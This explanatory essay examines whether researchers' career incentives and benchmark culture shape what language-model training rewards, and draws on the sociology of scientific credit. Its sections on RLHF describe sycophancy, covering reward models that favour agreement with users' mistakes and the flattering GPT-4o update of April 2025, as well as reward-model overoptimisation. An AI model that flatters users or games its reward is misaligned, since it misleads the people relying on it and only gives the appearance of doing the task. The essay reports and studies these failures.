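# How researchers' career incentives shape the behaviour that AI training rewards

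## How people decide what a model is rewarded for

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Training shapes how long a chatbot's answers are, what tone they take and how readily it agrees with the user. The people who design the training decide which answers count as good and adjust the model until it gives more of them. Most of these people are researchers and engineers, whose reputations and chances of promotion can improve when their models do well in public comparisons. It is reasonable to suspect that this affects which answers they reward. Judging whether it does requires knowing where people make choices in the training.

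### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right continuation more probable. The resulting "base model" holds a lot of information but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which had also gone through the later stages of training, produced Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

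Those later stages make up post-training, in which developers teach a model how to behave. The classic method comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Its developers first trained the model to imitate good answers, using roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. They then collected preference data, records of which of two or more answers a person (or, these days, often another model) judged better. They used these to train a second model, called a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how well the answer would do in such a comparison. In the last step, the main model wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step gives the procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback,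 or RLHF. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started, because training it only to raise the score can make it produce nonsense.

Developers can do without a reward model for tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs with tests. Rewards from these checks are called verifiable rewards. Tülu 3 used them on about 10,000 prompts in 2024, and DeepSeek soon made them central to training R1. Several recipes from 2026 go further, according to Lambert. Developers train a specialist model for each domain using a lot of reinforcement learning, then distil the specialists (nine for Kimi K3) into one model.

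### A weak business plan

Many questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Suppose a user sends a plan for a café that needs 400 customers a day, in a village of 900 people, and asks whether the plan is good. The model drafts two answers. One praises the user's vision and suggests a loyalty card. The other points out that nearly half the village would have to come in every day and the café will probably lose money.

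A rater now compares the two. The first answer is warm and pleasant to read, the second is a disappointment, and the rater has no stake in the café. Say that 73 raters in 100 pick the praise. The usual reward model turns such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

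A 73 per cent win rate corresponds to a difference of about 1 between the two answers' reward scores. The calculation uses no information about cafés. A single comparison has little effect, but if encouraging answers keep winning over thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns to score encouragement higher, even on questions that weren't in its training data.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a second formula to analyse how this affects the main model under idealised training. The new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ measures how strongly the training favours higher scores. If the model used to praise the plan 30 per cent of the time (an invented figure, like the 73) and praise scores 1 point higher, that rises to 54 per cent with a $\beta$ of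 1 and 76 per cent with a $\beta$ of 2. Because the formula only multiplies existing probabilities, a model that never praised hopeless plans would not start.

The resulting fault is called sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models give it higher scores. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeable answers scored higher on average. When they then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the top score, agreement with the mistake rose on those questions and fell on the others. The same process can therefore train sycophancy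 in or out, depending on which answers score higher, and on most of these questions the corrections did. It is much less clear whether that would hold for business plans, where the rater has no fact to look up.

### Where the choices are

Teams use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to tell whether a model is improving. A leaderboard ranks models publicly, either by benchmark score or by people's votes. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the big laboratories try to raise their scores on about 50 priority evaluations and then publish some of the results. He says they also use benchmark scores to choose the mix of training data, the technical settings and the version they release. If none of the 50 evaluations tests how a model responds to a bad business plan, the team won't see the harm from a change that makes the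 model more flattering.

Human raters also shape what a model is rewarded for. Developers often buy preference data from specialised companies, and the two sides agree on long written instructions covering priorities and awkward cases. Those instructions settle whether "helpful" includes unwelcome news and who does the rating. Lambert describes a small contract of about half a million dollars over six weeks, with weekly deliveries and the hope that the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, since that person shares any mistake in the question.

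Developers also pick the tasks for reinforcement learning, decide what an automatic check will accept, and set how much each reward counts relative to the others. Finally, someone chooses which checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) to release.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it praised nearly everything. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* lists, among the reported cases, its approval of a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users.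 Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI had not wanted this behaviour. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act, tells them not to be sycophantic, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. The reward did not match this written aim, and the model learned the behaviour that was rewarded. The episode gives evidence about user approval and the company's judgement of its product as motives, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone's career.

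### Goodhart's law

A measure tends to become less informative once people are rewarded for raising it. For example, a thumbs-up is a fair sign of a good answer until someone trains a model to get more of them. This rule is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated a version of it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy.

In the early 2000s, for example, Britain's National Health Service paid general practices to offer appointments within 24 or 48 hours. According to the Health Foundation's *GP waiting times*, by 2005 the practices' own data showed 99.9 per cent success, but only 74 per cent of patients reported being seen within 48 hours. Some practices had held back advance slots to hit the target, which made it harder for patients to book for the following week, a part of the service the target did not cover.

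In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does not help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed. When very large gaps are not too rare, the top scores tend to come from cases where the measure is badly wrong, and harm becomes more likely. A popular benchmark is therefore not necessarily worthless just because people are trying to do well on it.

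### The argument in five premises

Credit here means recognition from colleagues for a result. Researchers can use that recognition to get jobs, funding and promotions.

1. Researchers' careers depend on credit.
2. In machine learning, credit follows benchmark scores and colleagues' attention.
3. The same scores guide training.
4. Training strengthens what the scores reward and neglects what they omit.
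5. Models would behave differently if credit were given for other things.

Records of hiring, promotion and funding can show that researchers' careers depend on getting credit for their work, and sociologists of science have theories about why. But most of this research concerns universities, while the largest models are trained by companies. At a company, a manager's opinion may matter more than the admiration of others in the field.

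Showing that researchers get more credit for raising benchmark scores would require comparing work that raised a score with work of similar quality that did not, to see which was published and cited more and which researchers were hired. Researchers' complaints about the pressure to raise scores are weaker evidence, but still useful. People also seem less impressed by scores than they used to be. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores differed very little, and Lambert thought the differences did not show which one to use.

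The link between evaluation scores and training is already well documented, including in Lambert's lecture. It is less clear that the scores that steer training are the same ones that build researchers' public reputations. Many of the evaluations used inside a laboratory are private, so a good score can earn someone a promotion but not recognition at a conference. Popular benchmarks may also partly reflect goals that laboratories already had, rather than setting those goals. Lambert describes them as reflections of what developers were trying to train at the time: chat in 2022 and 2023, then mathematics and code, and now professional work.

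The right way to test whether training strengthens what scores reward is an experiment that changes only the reward. Several experiments come close. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, summarises a finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality, as measured by a better reward model. Lambert reports a similar test from Anthropic in 2022. Researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each part, then used one to train the chatbot and the other only to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's scores stopped carrying over to the second's.

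*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical argument for why goals left out of an objective get neglected. In its model, a person cares about several things, a machine's objective includes only some of them, and resources are limited. If the optimisation converges, everything left out ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could still trade some of it for more of what the objective includes. In the paper's example, a site that recommends content has four goals and a limited budget of attention, such that the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the site's objective includes only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, those two rise to about 7 each, variety and the community's well-being fall to zero, and the total drops to about 14.

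The result depends on the goals competing, as pleasing the café owner and correcting him do. Being good at algebra and being honest about business plans probably compete little or not at all, so a team that chases an algebra score may not make its model any less honest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who keeps revising the objective can end up better off, at least in theory, and laboratories do replace their benchmarks as they become less useful.

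The last premise is the hardest to support, and it does not follow from the other four. Even if those four are true, a laboratory whose researchers were indifferent to their careers might still have released the same flattering model if users enjoy praise and companies want to keep their users. A case in which the sources of credit changed while the market stayed the same would help support the premise. For example, a test for some neglected behaviour might become prestigious, and models might then improve on that behaviour first where researchers care about the prestige.

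Career incentives, company profit and user demand are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same decision. An engineer might add a thumbs-up reward because a rising approval rate will look good in her performance review, because satisfied users renew their subscriptions, or because users have asked for a friendlier chatbot, and the resulting model would be the same. One can separate these motives only in cases where they would lead to different decisions. A university group with nothing to sell is very unlikely to be chasing a leaderboard position for revenue. User demand does not explain a habit that raises a model's scores but annoys users, though marketing might, since companies advertise their scores. User demand also depends on whom one asks, and when. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the April update, but within days of its full release many others were complaining about it on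 social media.

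## Scientific credit and what it does to research

Since the 1950s, sociologists, economists and philosophers have studied the first premise, that researchers' careers depend on credit, mostly in universities. Few of them doubt it, but they disagree about whether a community of people who want credit learns more than one whose members only want the truth.

### Where credit comes from

In 1957 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton tried to explain why scientists fight so bitterly over who discovered something first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. He noticed that modest scientists fought too, and that bystanders with nothing to gain often took sides. He concluded that the fights come from the way science rewards people, rather than from vanity. A scientist who publishes a finding lets everyone use it, so the only thing left to own is the credit for finding it first. Scholars now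 call this the priority rule. In *Race to the bottom*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein describe credit as the currency of scientific careers.

When a famous scientist and an unknown one achieve the same thing, the famous one tends to get more of the credit. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) names this effect after a line in Matthew's Gospel about those who have much receiving more. Fame also makes a scientist's later papers more visible to colleagues. The philosopher Michael Strevens notes in *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science* (2006) that even the scientists who benefit from the effect regard it as unfair, though he argues that it allocates credit fairly. Fair or not, the effect makes early credit especially valuable to a young researcher, because it increases the credit for later work.

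Bruno Latour spent about two years in the 1970s observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and Steve Woolgar described credit as part of a cycle. Recognition for a paper helps a scientist get a grant, the grant pays for equipment and staff, the staff produce data, and the data go into papers that bring more recognition. On this account, scientists want recognition largely because it lets them continue their research, so even those who care only about the science have to keep earning it.

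Hill and Stein estimated how much scientists lose by publishing second. Biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. Sometimes two teams deposit the same structure at about the same time without knowing of each other, and one publishes first. Hill and Stein examined more than 1,600 of these races from 1999 to 2017. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), the second team was only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all, but it was almost 20 per cent less likely to get into a top-ten journal, and its paper received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years.

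So being first is an advantage, but coming second does much less harm than scientists believe. The 877 structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey thought they had a 27 per cent chance of losing a race like this, when the real figure was 3 per cent. They also expected a loss to reduce their citations by 59 per cent. Scientists who believe this will hurry more than the real penalty justifies.

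Citations and journal publications are forms of credit, but whether they lead to jobs needs separate evidence. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites a study of evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation. New recruits had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Papers have more co-authors than they used to, which probably explains part of the increase. Still, the figures suggest that applicants need a long list of papers to get hired.

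### How wanting a prize can help

In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no available force could move a continent, so nearly all geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it, and the theory turned out to be broadly right. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses this case to argue that a scientific community can benefit when some members pursue an idea that looks worse than its rival, and then asks what would motivate a scientist to do this.

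Take ten chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use method A or method B, and the chance that a method succeeds depends on how many of them, $n$, use it:

$$P_A(n) = 0.5\,(1 - e^{-n/2}) \qquad P_B(n) = 0.3\,(1 - e^{-n/2})$$

The numbers are invented, but the formula is one of Kitcher's. The first few people on a method help a lot and later ones add less. With unlimited staff, A would succeed 50 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed, so their chances can be added.

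Suppose the chemists care only about the truth, and each picks the more promising method without considering the others' choices. All ten choose A, which gives them a 50 per cent chance of finding the structure. If four of them switched to B, A's chances would fall by only about 2 percentage points, while B's would rise from zero to 26 per cent.

Now suppose that the chemists want a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of being the winner.

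| Chemists on A and B | Chance that someone finds the structure | Prize chance for each person on A | Prize chance for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 50% | 5.0% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 61% | 5.5% | 11.8% |
| 8 and 2 | 68% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| 7 and 3 | 72% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| 6 and 4 | 73% | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| 5 and 5 | 73% | 9.2% | 5.5% |

With all ten chemists on A, each has a 5.0 per cent chance of the prize. Moving to B alone would raise a chemist's chance to 11.8 per cent, so somebody moves. The second to move raises her chance from 5.5 to 9.5 per cent, and the third from 6.1 to 7.8. A fourth would lower hers from 6.9 to 6.5 per cent, so she stays. The three on B have no reason to go back. Together the chemists have a 72 per cent chance of finding the structure, less than two points below the best they could do, although none of them was trying to help the others. Kitcher shows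 that when methods respond quickly to extra people, the stable share on A is roughly A's potential divided by the combined potential of A and B, which here would be 6.25 chemists out of ten.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens applies similar reasoning to the priority rule, which rewards only the first to make a discovery. He argues that the rule makes sense as a way of distributing researchers among projects, even though it looks wasteful because someone who comes a close second may have done equally good work. Society gains little from making the same discovery twice, and rewarding only the winner discourages people from joining a project that already has plenty of staff.

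The argument depends on fairly demanding conditions. Kitcher points out that a method may need several people before it has any chance of working. In the example above, if B were useless with fewer than three chemists, nobody would switch to it alone, and all ten would stay on A. Three could still gain by switching together, so Kitcher thinks it can help if laboratory directors take their graduate students with them when they change direction.

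Scientists also have to know what everyone else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people to succeed. They used one of Strevens's reward schemes, in which scientists earn credit for how much they add to their project's chances of success. They placed the scientists at random on a grid and let each one see only the choices of those within a set distance. With a range of about 24 units, everyone could see everyone, and most scientists worked on the harder project, as they should have. At 12 units or less, most chose the easier one, and below 7, nobody worked on the harder one.

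Kitcher's comparison also somewhat overstates the case for credit. As he acknowledges, truth-seekers who thought about the whole community's chances would also divide themselves between the methods, and a funding agency could pay some of them to use method B. But he does show that ambition can produce a sensible division of labour without anyone planning it.

He also assumes that everybody can tell whether an answer is correct, so nobody wins the prize with a wrong structure. In a lot of research, it takes years to find out.

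### How careless methods can spread

Smaldino and McElreath simulated a scientific field in which mistakes are hard to spot. It has 100 laboratories, none of which cheats. They test new hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and can publish only positive results. Each laboratory has an effort level between 1 and 100. More effort leads to fewer false positives but also fewer studies, because careful work takes longer.

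At each step, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks ten more, and the one with the most credit from its publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods, occasionally with a small change.

All the laboratories begin with an effort of 75, at which they detect 80 per cent of true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of false ones. If 100 out of 1,000 hypotheses are true, they publish 80 correct findings and 45 wrong ones, so 36 per cent of the published findings are wrong even though every laboratory is careful. With an effort of 1, the model's formula gives a false-positive rate of 67 per cent, and the same 1,000 hypotheses would produce 80 correct findings and 600 wrong ones. The careless laboratory also starts 1.6 times as many studies. It therefore publishes nearly nine times as many findings as the careful one,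 and 88 per cent of them are wrong.

Average effort fell over the simulation, and false findings became more common. Smaldino and McElreath next tried to stop this by having laboratories check one another's results. They made the checks publishable and worth half as much as a new finding. A laboratory whose original finding failed a check lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still fell. When half of all studies were checks, it fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

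To see why, they compared careful and careless laboratories in a simpler version without evolution. With enough checking, careful laboratories scored better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores. Those top scores matter because the full model lets the best laboratory out of ten reproduce. Competition for professorships resembles the model in this respect, since many people apply and very few get one. A field that gave steady support to every competent laboratory might have a different outcome.

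The simulation is a poor guide to how quickly the decline would happen. It ran for a million steps, or about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, and the speed depends on how often methods change and by how much. Smaldino and McElreath also did not test the full range of possible settings. They think the decline would occur as long as either negative results are harder to publish or less effort leads to more output.

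Smaldino and McElreath looked for evidence in real research by examining statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. The psychologist Jacob Cohen had warned in 1962 that most psychology studies had too little of it. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times in four, and power did not improve over the period. One would expect this if small, quick studies help people's careers, but also if researchers misunderstand statistics or can't afford more participants, and we can't tell from the reviews which explanation is right. Smaldino and McElreath expect that some researchers cut corners knowingly while others are doing their best with methods that happen to have succeeded.

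### Races for important proteins

Hill and Stein have more direct evidence that competition for credit affects quality. Software scores every structure in the Protein Data Bank on measures such as how well the model of the protein fits the experimental data, so they could compare the quality of structures without relying on reputation. The archive also has dates that show how long each project took.

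Some proteins are much more interesting than others, perhaps because they are linked to a disease. Hill and Stein used each protein's characteristics to estimate how much attention its structure would attract. More teams worked on the promising proteins, and in the most competitive races they deposited their results about two months earlier than scientists did for lower-priority proteins. The structures were also worse, although, as Hill told Kellogg Insight, one might have expected people to take particular care over the proteins that matter most.

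Important proteins might be more difficult to work on. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, which produced about 20 per cent of the structures. These groups work through long lists of proteins with government funding and never publish papers on most of them. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their structures should have dropped just as much on the promising proteins. SIEPR reports a weaker drop than among university researchers. The groups may differ from university laboratories in other ways, such as their equipment, but the comparison makes it likely that the race causes a good part of the problem.

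Other scientists often come back to an important protein and produce a better structure. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between two and six billion dollars since 1971. Some of that money may have been well spent, because getting a rough structure early can be more useful than waiting for a good one.

### Citations and crowded topics

Universities reward citations as well as priority, and most citations come from people who work on the same topic. *Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026) models how this affects which topics researchers choose. A researcher can search for a new topic, which earns no citations, or work on an existing one, which earns citations whether or not the topic turns out to be important. Sometimes bad news about a topic means it would be best for society if everyone dropped it. In the model, researchers do drop it if they have no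 interest in citations, but they all stay if citations matter enough for their careers. Lowery and colleagues call this an academic bubble.

Kitcher's chemists spread out across methods because each extra chemist on a method reduces the others' chances of winning the prize. The same self-interest keeps these researchers together on popular topics, where each extra researcher is another person who may cite their papers.

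Lowery and colleagues tested the idea on 857,025 papers about human genes from 1980 to 2018. They measured a gene's importance by counting the diseases linked to it in genome-wide association studies, which scan the whole genome instead of starting from genes that scientists already find interesting. They then compared papers on genes of similar importance, allowing for the journal, the type of disease and the lead researcher. Papers on less-studied genes received about 0.2 fewer citations a year, which is around 7 per cent of the average paper's 2.85.

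They found a penalty again when they compared genes that have a counterpart in mice, which scientists study more, with genes that don't. But mouse experiments may also lead to better papers, which would earn more citations anyway, so this second result adds only a little evidence.

Senior researchers tended to choose less crowded genes, and so did scientists employed directly by the US National Institutes of Health. Both groups probably need citations less, which fits the theory. The harm from crowding is harder to judge, because papers on crowded genes received more citations from clinical research but fewer from company patents.

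Abolishing the reward for citations could also make matters worse. If researchers were rewarded only when a topic proved fruitful, many would avoid the risk or leave the work to others. In the model, society sometimes has to reward research on bad topics to get enough research on good ones.

### Motive and selection

Many scientists would say that none of this describes them, because they went into research out of curiosity and would be ashamed to publish work they knew was sloppy. Smaldino largely agrees. He writes for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that fraud does happen, but that he chooses to believe most scientists really want to learn about the world.

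His explanation works even if they do, because it requires only that researchers use different methods, that some methods lead to more successful careers, and that younger people learn from those who succeeded. Suppose one psychologist always tests 400 people because her supervisor did, and another tests 40 because his did. Both believe they are doing it properly. The second psychologist finishes more studies and finds more surprising effects, some of which aren't real. A university hires him, and he teaches his students to test 40 people. Neither psychologist has done anything for the sake of a career, but the next generation will run smaller studies. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer over the generations without any giraffe stretching its neck.

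Motive should change behaviour faster than selection does. A person who responds to a reward can adjust as soon as the reward changes, while selection works by changing who stays in a field and whom newcomers copy. The rush in structural biology looks mostly like motive, since the scientists in the survey were afraid of losing races. The long history of underpowered studies fits selection better, because decades of warnings from statisticians had little effect.

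So a researcher can truthfully say that he doesn't care about credit, even though incentives may have shaped the way he works. But denying a motive doesn't prove that selection is operating. That would require evidence that the people with careless methods got the jobs and that others then copied them.

Conscientious researchers can still make a difference, especially by working to change the rules. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) simulated a funding agency that first rejects proposals with poor methods and then chooses among the rest by lottery. This reduced the rate of false findings, particularly when journals also published more negative results and peer review improved. Without such funding, those two reforms could still reduce false findings but were less likely to improve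 researchers' methods.

### What to expect from a cheap public measure

Paper counts and machine-learning benchmark scores take almost no effort to produce, and anyone can understand them. Where such a number brings credit, people will find ways to raise it, and the easiest ways will tend to spread. How much harm this does depends on whether the number can go up without the work getting better. Ambition is useful among Kitcher's chemists because they can win only by finding the structure, whereas Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories can get ahead by publishing mistakes.

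Researchers will probably also choose to work on whatever the number measures, especially if colleagues who could notice and cite them work on it too. That could leave too few people working on other valuable questions. Where most of the credit goes to whoever is first, researchers are likely to rush most on the problems that people care about most.

These effects should be weaker among researchers who need the credit less. If tenured professors and newcomers chase a score equally hard, the cause is probably something other than career pressure, such as a funder that demands it or a real belief that the score matters.

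## Why credit in machine learning follows scores and colleagues' attention

In machine learning, the easily obtained public number is the benchmark score, and researchers adopted it for good reasons. In the early 1960s, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwritten letters and digits. Each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell whose was best. Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards and tried other people's methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning had reported an accuracy of 78.4 per cent for their method. Orr and Kang recount in *AI as a Sport* (2024) that it got 19.6 per cent of the shared characters right.

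The new handwriting may have been harder to read, so this doesn't mean that Bledsoe and Browning had cheated. But it was now clear how little a reported accuracy meant without the data behind it. Highleyman offered to mail copies of his collection to anyone who paid the costs. Other laboratories made it their standard, although he warned that it was too incomplete to be a proper one.

### Scores that outsiders could read

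Public funders made shared tests routine. In the 1960s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. The results were disappointing, and the funding stopped in the 1970s. It resumed in 1986 under DARPA manager Charles Wayne, who required a precisely defined task, the same data for every team, and scoring by a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some researchers hated being tested this way and compared it to first grade. But teams began testing their own systems every hour, and some laboratories took part without DARPA funding.

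American government projects usually run for about five years, but language technology had nearly continuous funding for three decades, according to Church and Kordoni (2022). In *Emerging Trends*, they cite the linguist Mark Liberman's view that Wayne's evaluations were the reason. Officials could see progress in the rising scores without having to rely on scientists' word.

In October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system. It released 100 million ratings and ranked the entries on a public leaderboard. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, including hobbyists. A team led by AT&T researchers won in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the winning combination, because the extra accuracy wasn't worth the engineering effort. But the contest got many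 people used to the idea that the best researcher is the one at the top of the leaderboard.

Benchmark scores led researchers to drop neural networks and, a decade later, to take them up again. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues recall in *Position* (2026) that in the late 1990s and early 2000s a rival method, the support vector machine, looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day. Neural networks went out of fashion. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics chips won the yearly image recognition contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and researchers in vision, speech and language soon switched to neural networks.

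### A few datasets from a few places

If researchers get credit for scores that their colleagues recognise, they should crowd onto the same tests. In 2021 Koch, Denton and colleagues, in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far they do. They used Papers With Code, a website that matched papers with the datasets they used. For each of 133 areas of research, they counted how often papers used each dataset between 2015 and 2020, and summed up the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

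$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average use. A value of 0 means papers use all the datasets equally, and a value near 1 means nearly all papers use the same one. For example, if papers in an area used five datasets 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times, the formula gives 0.48. Koch and colleagues' correction for small samples raises this to 0.60, the median for research areas in 2020. After allowing for each area's size and age, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 from 2015 to 2020.

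More than half of the 43,140 dataset uses in the sample involved datasets introduced by just twelve institutions. Eight were universities or non-profit institutes, such as Stanford and Princeton, and four were companies: Microsoft, Google, AT&T and Facebook.

Researchers crowd onto the same datasets even though they have alternatives. In most areas, they had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other areas, but they often used the borrowed ones more. Only 7.49 per cent of the papers on image generation tested their models on a dataset made for image generation. Koch and colleagues think researchers choose a famous dataset, even where a less famous one would suit the question better, because a good result on it makes their work look legitimate.

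That explanation is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it. Good datasets are expensive to make, and results are easier to interpret when other people have used the same data, so even a researcher who didn't care about credit might pick a famous dataset. The rise in concentration was also weaker in language processing, the area that chatbots come from, and whether concentration rose or fell there depended on the statistical model. Church and Kordoni add that Papers With Code covered some fields poorly, including medicine and speech, so the twelve institutions may not be the right twelve for machine learning as a whole.

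### What gets a paper past reviewers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteers review each submission, usually in a single round. Many authors complain that these reviewers look only for a record score. Church and Kordoni repeat a tweet about a three-line review whose main objection was that the results did not beat the state of the art, the best score reported so far. They blame such reviews on the way conferences assign papers. In November 2021 the Association for Computational Linguistics received about 3,000 submissions, roughly ten times as many as Church had handled for a related conference in 1999. Software matched papers with reviewers, and every author had to review, including students. Authors who can't count on a reviewer who knows the subject need an argument that would persuade any reviewer, such as a record score.

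Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, suspect that reviewers also excuse weak explanations when the scores are strong. A reviewer who rejects a flawed paper has no guarantee that the next conference will notice the flaws, so she may see little point in rejecting it. They think complexity impresses reviewers too. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper of his needed more equations because of how reviewers judge papers. Authors often change several things at once without removing each in turn to see which raised the score, and the paper then looks more inventive than it would if they had checked.

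The most convincing evidence comes from research on film recommendations. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) examines MovieLens 10M, a dataset of ten million film ratings on which researchers had reported steady progress for five years at leading conferences. Methods are usually scored by their error in stars, so lower is better. Each new paper compared its method with older ones, called baselines, and beat them easily. One baseline was matrix factorisation, which describes every user and film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Rendle and colleagues reran the baselines more carefully.

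| Method | Error in earlier papers | Error when Rendle and colleagues ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, standard training | 0.803 to 0.8256 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorisation, Bayesian training | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Best of the new methods | 0.7634 | not rerun |
| Bayesian version with extra information about users, films and dates | – | 0.7485 |

The Bayesian version had looked like one of the worst methods available, but it matched the best of the new ones when it was set up properly. With additions that mostly dated from the Netflix Prize a decade earlier, it won by about 0.015, nearly as much as the new methods had improved between 2013 and 2017. The earlier papers had followed good practice. Their data were public, and many of them reported statistically significant gains, but a significance test can't detect whether a rival method was set up badly.

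This went differently during the Netflix Prize. Contestants kept rerunning plain matrix factorisation, and its error on one of the contest's test sets fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. That drop is slightly larger than the leading teams' whole improvement between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives. Netflix paid for a low error achieved by any method, whereas a conference paper is expected to offer something new, so a good result with an old method is hard to publish.

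The comparison is useful because the data and scores were of much the same kind but the reward was different. It isn't a clean comparison, though, because Netflix also offered a million dollars and attracted thousands of teams. Koren had been on the winning team, so he may have known tricks for these methods that other researchers didn't. Rendle and colleagues stress how much experience it takes to run a method well.

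If they are right, the second premise needs correcting, because a high score earns credit in published research only when it belongs to a new method. Researchers who propose one have much more reason to tune it than to tune the methods they compare it with. Lipton and Steinhardt cite an earlier, similar case in language modelling. Melis and colleagues found that a series of published improvements came from better tuning, and that a design hardly changed since 1997 beat the newer ones when it was tuned as carefully.

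It is unclear whether a record score actually gets papers accepted. Lipton and Steinhardt label their account of the causes as speculation. Church and Kordoni write that authors have learned from experience that chasing records works on random reviewers, but they give no acceptance figures. Researchers could measure the effect by sending reviewers two versions of a paper that differ only in the score.

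There are exceptions. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes, did not claim that its images were better than those of existing methods. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and Lotfi and colleagues count it among the most cited papers in the history of machine learning. We can't tell from one famous success, though, how many similar papers fared worse.

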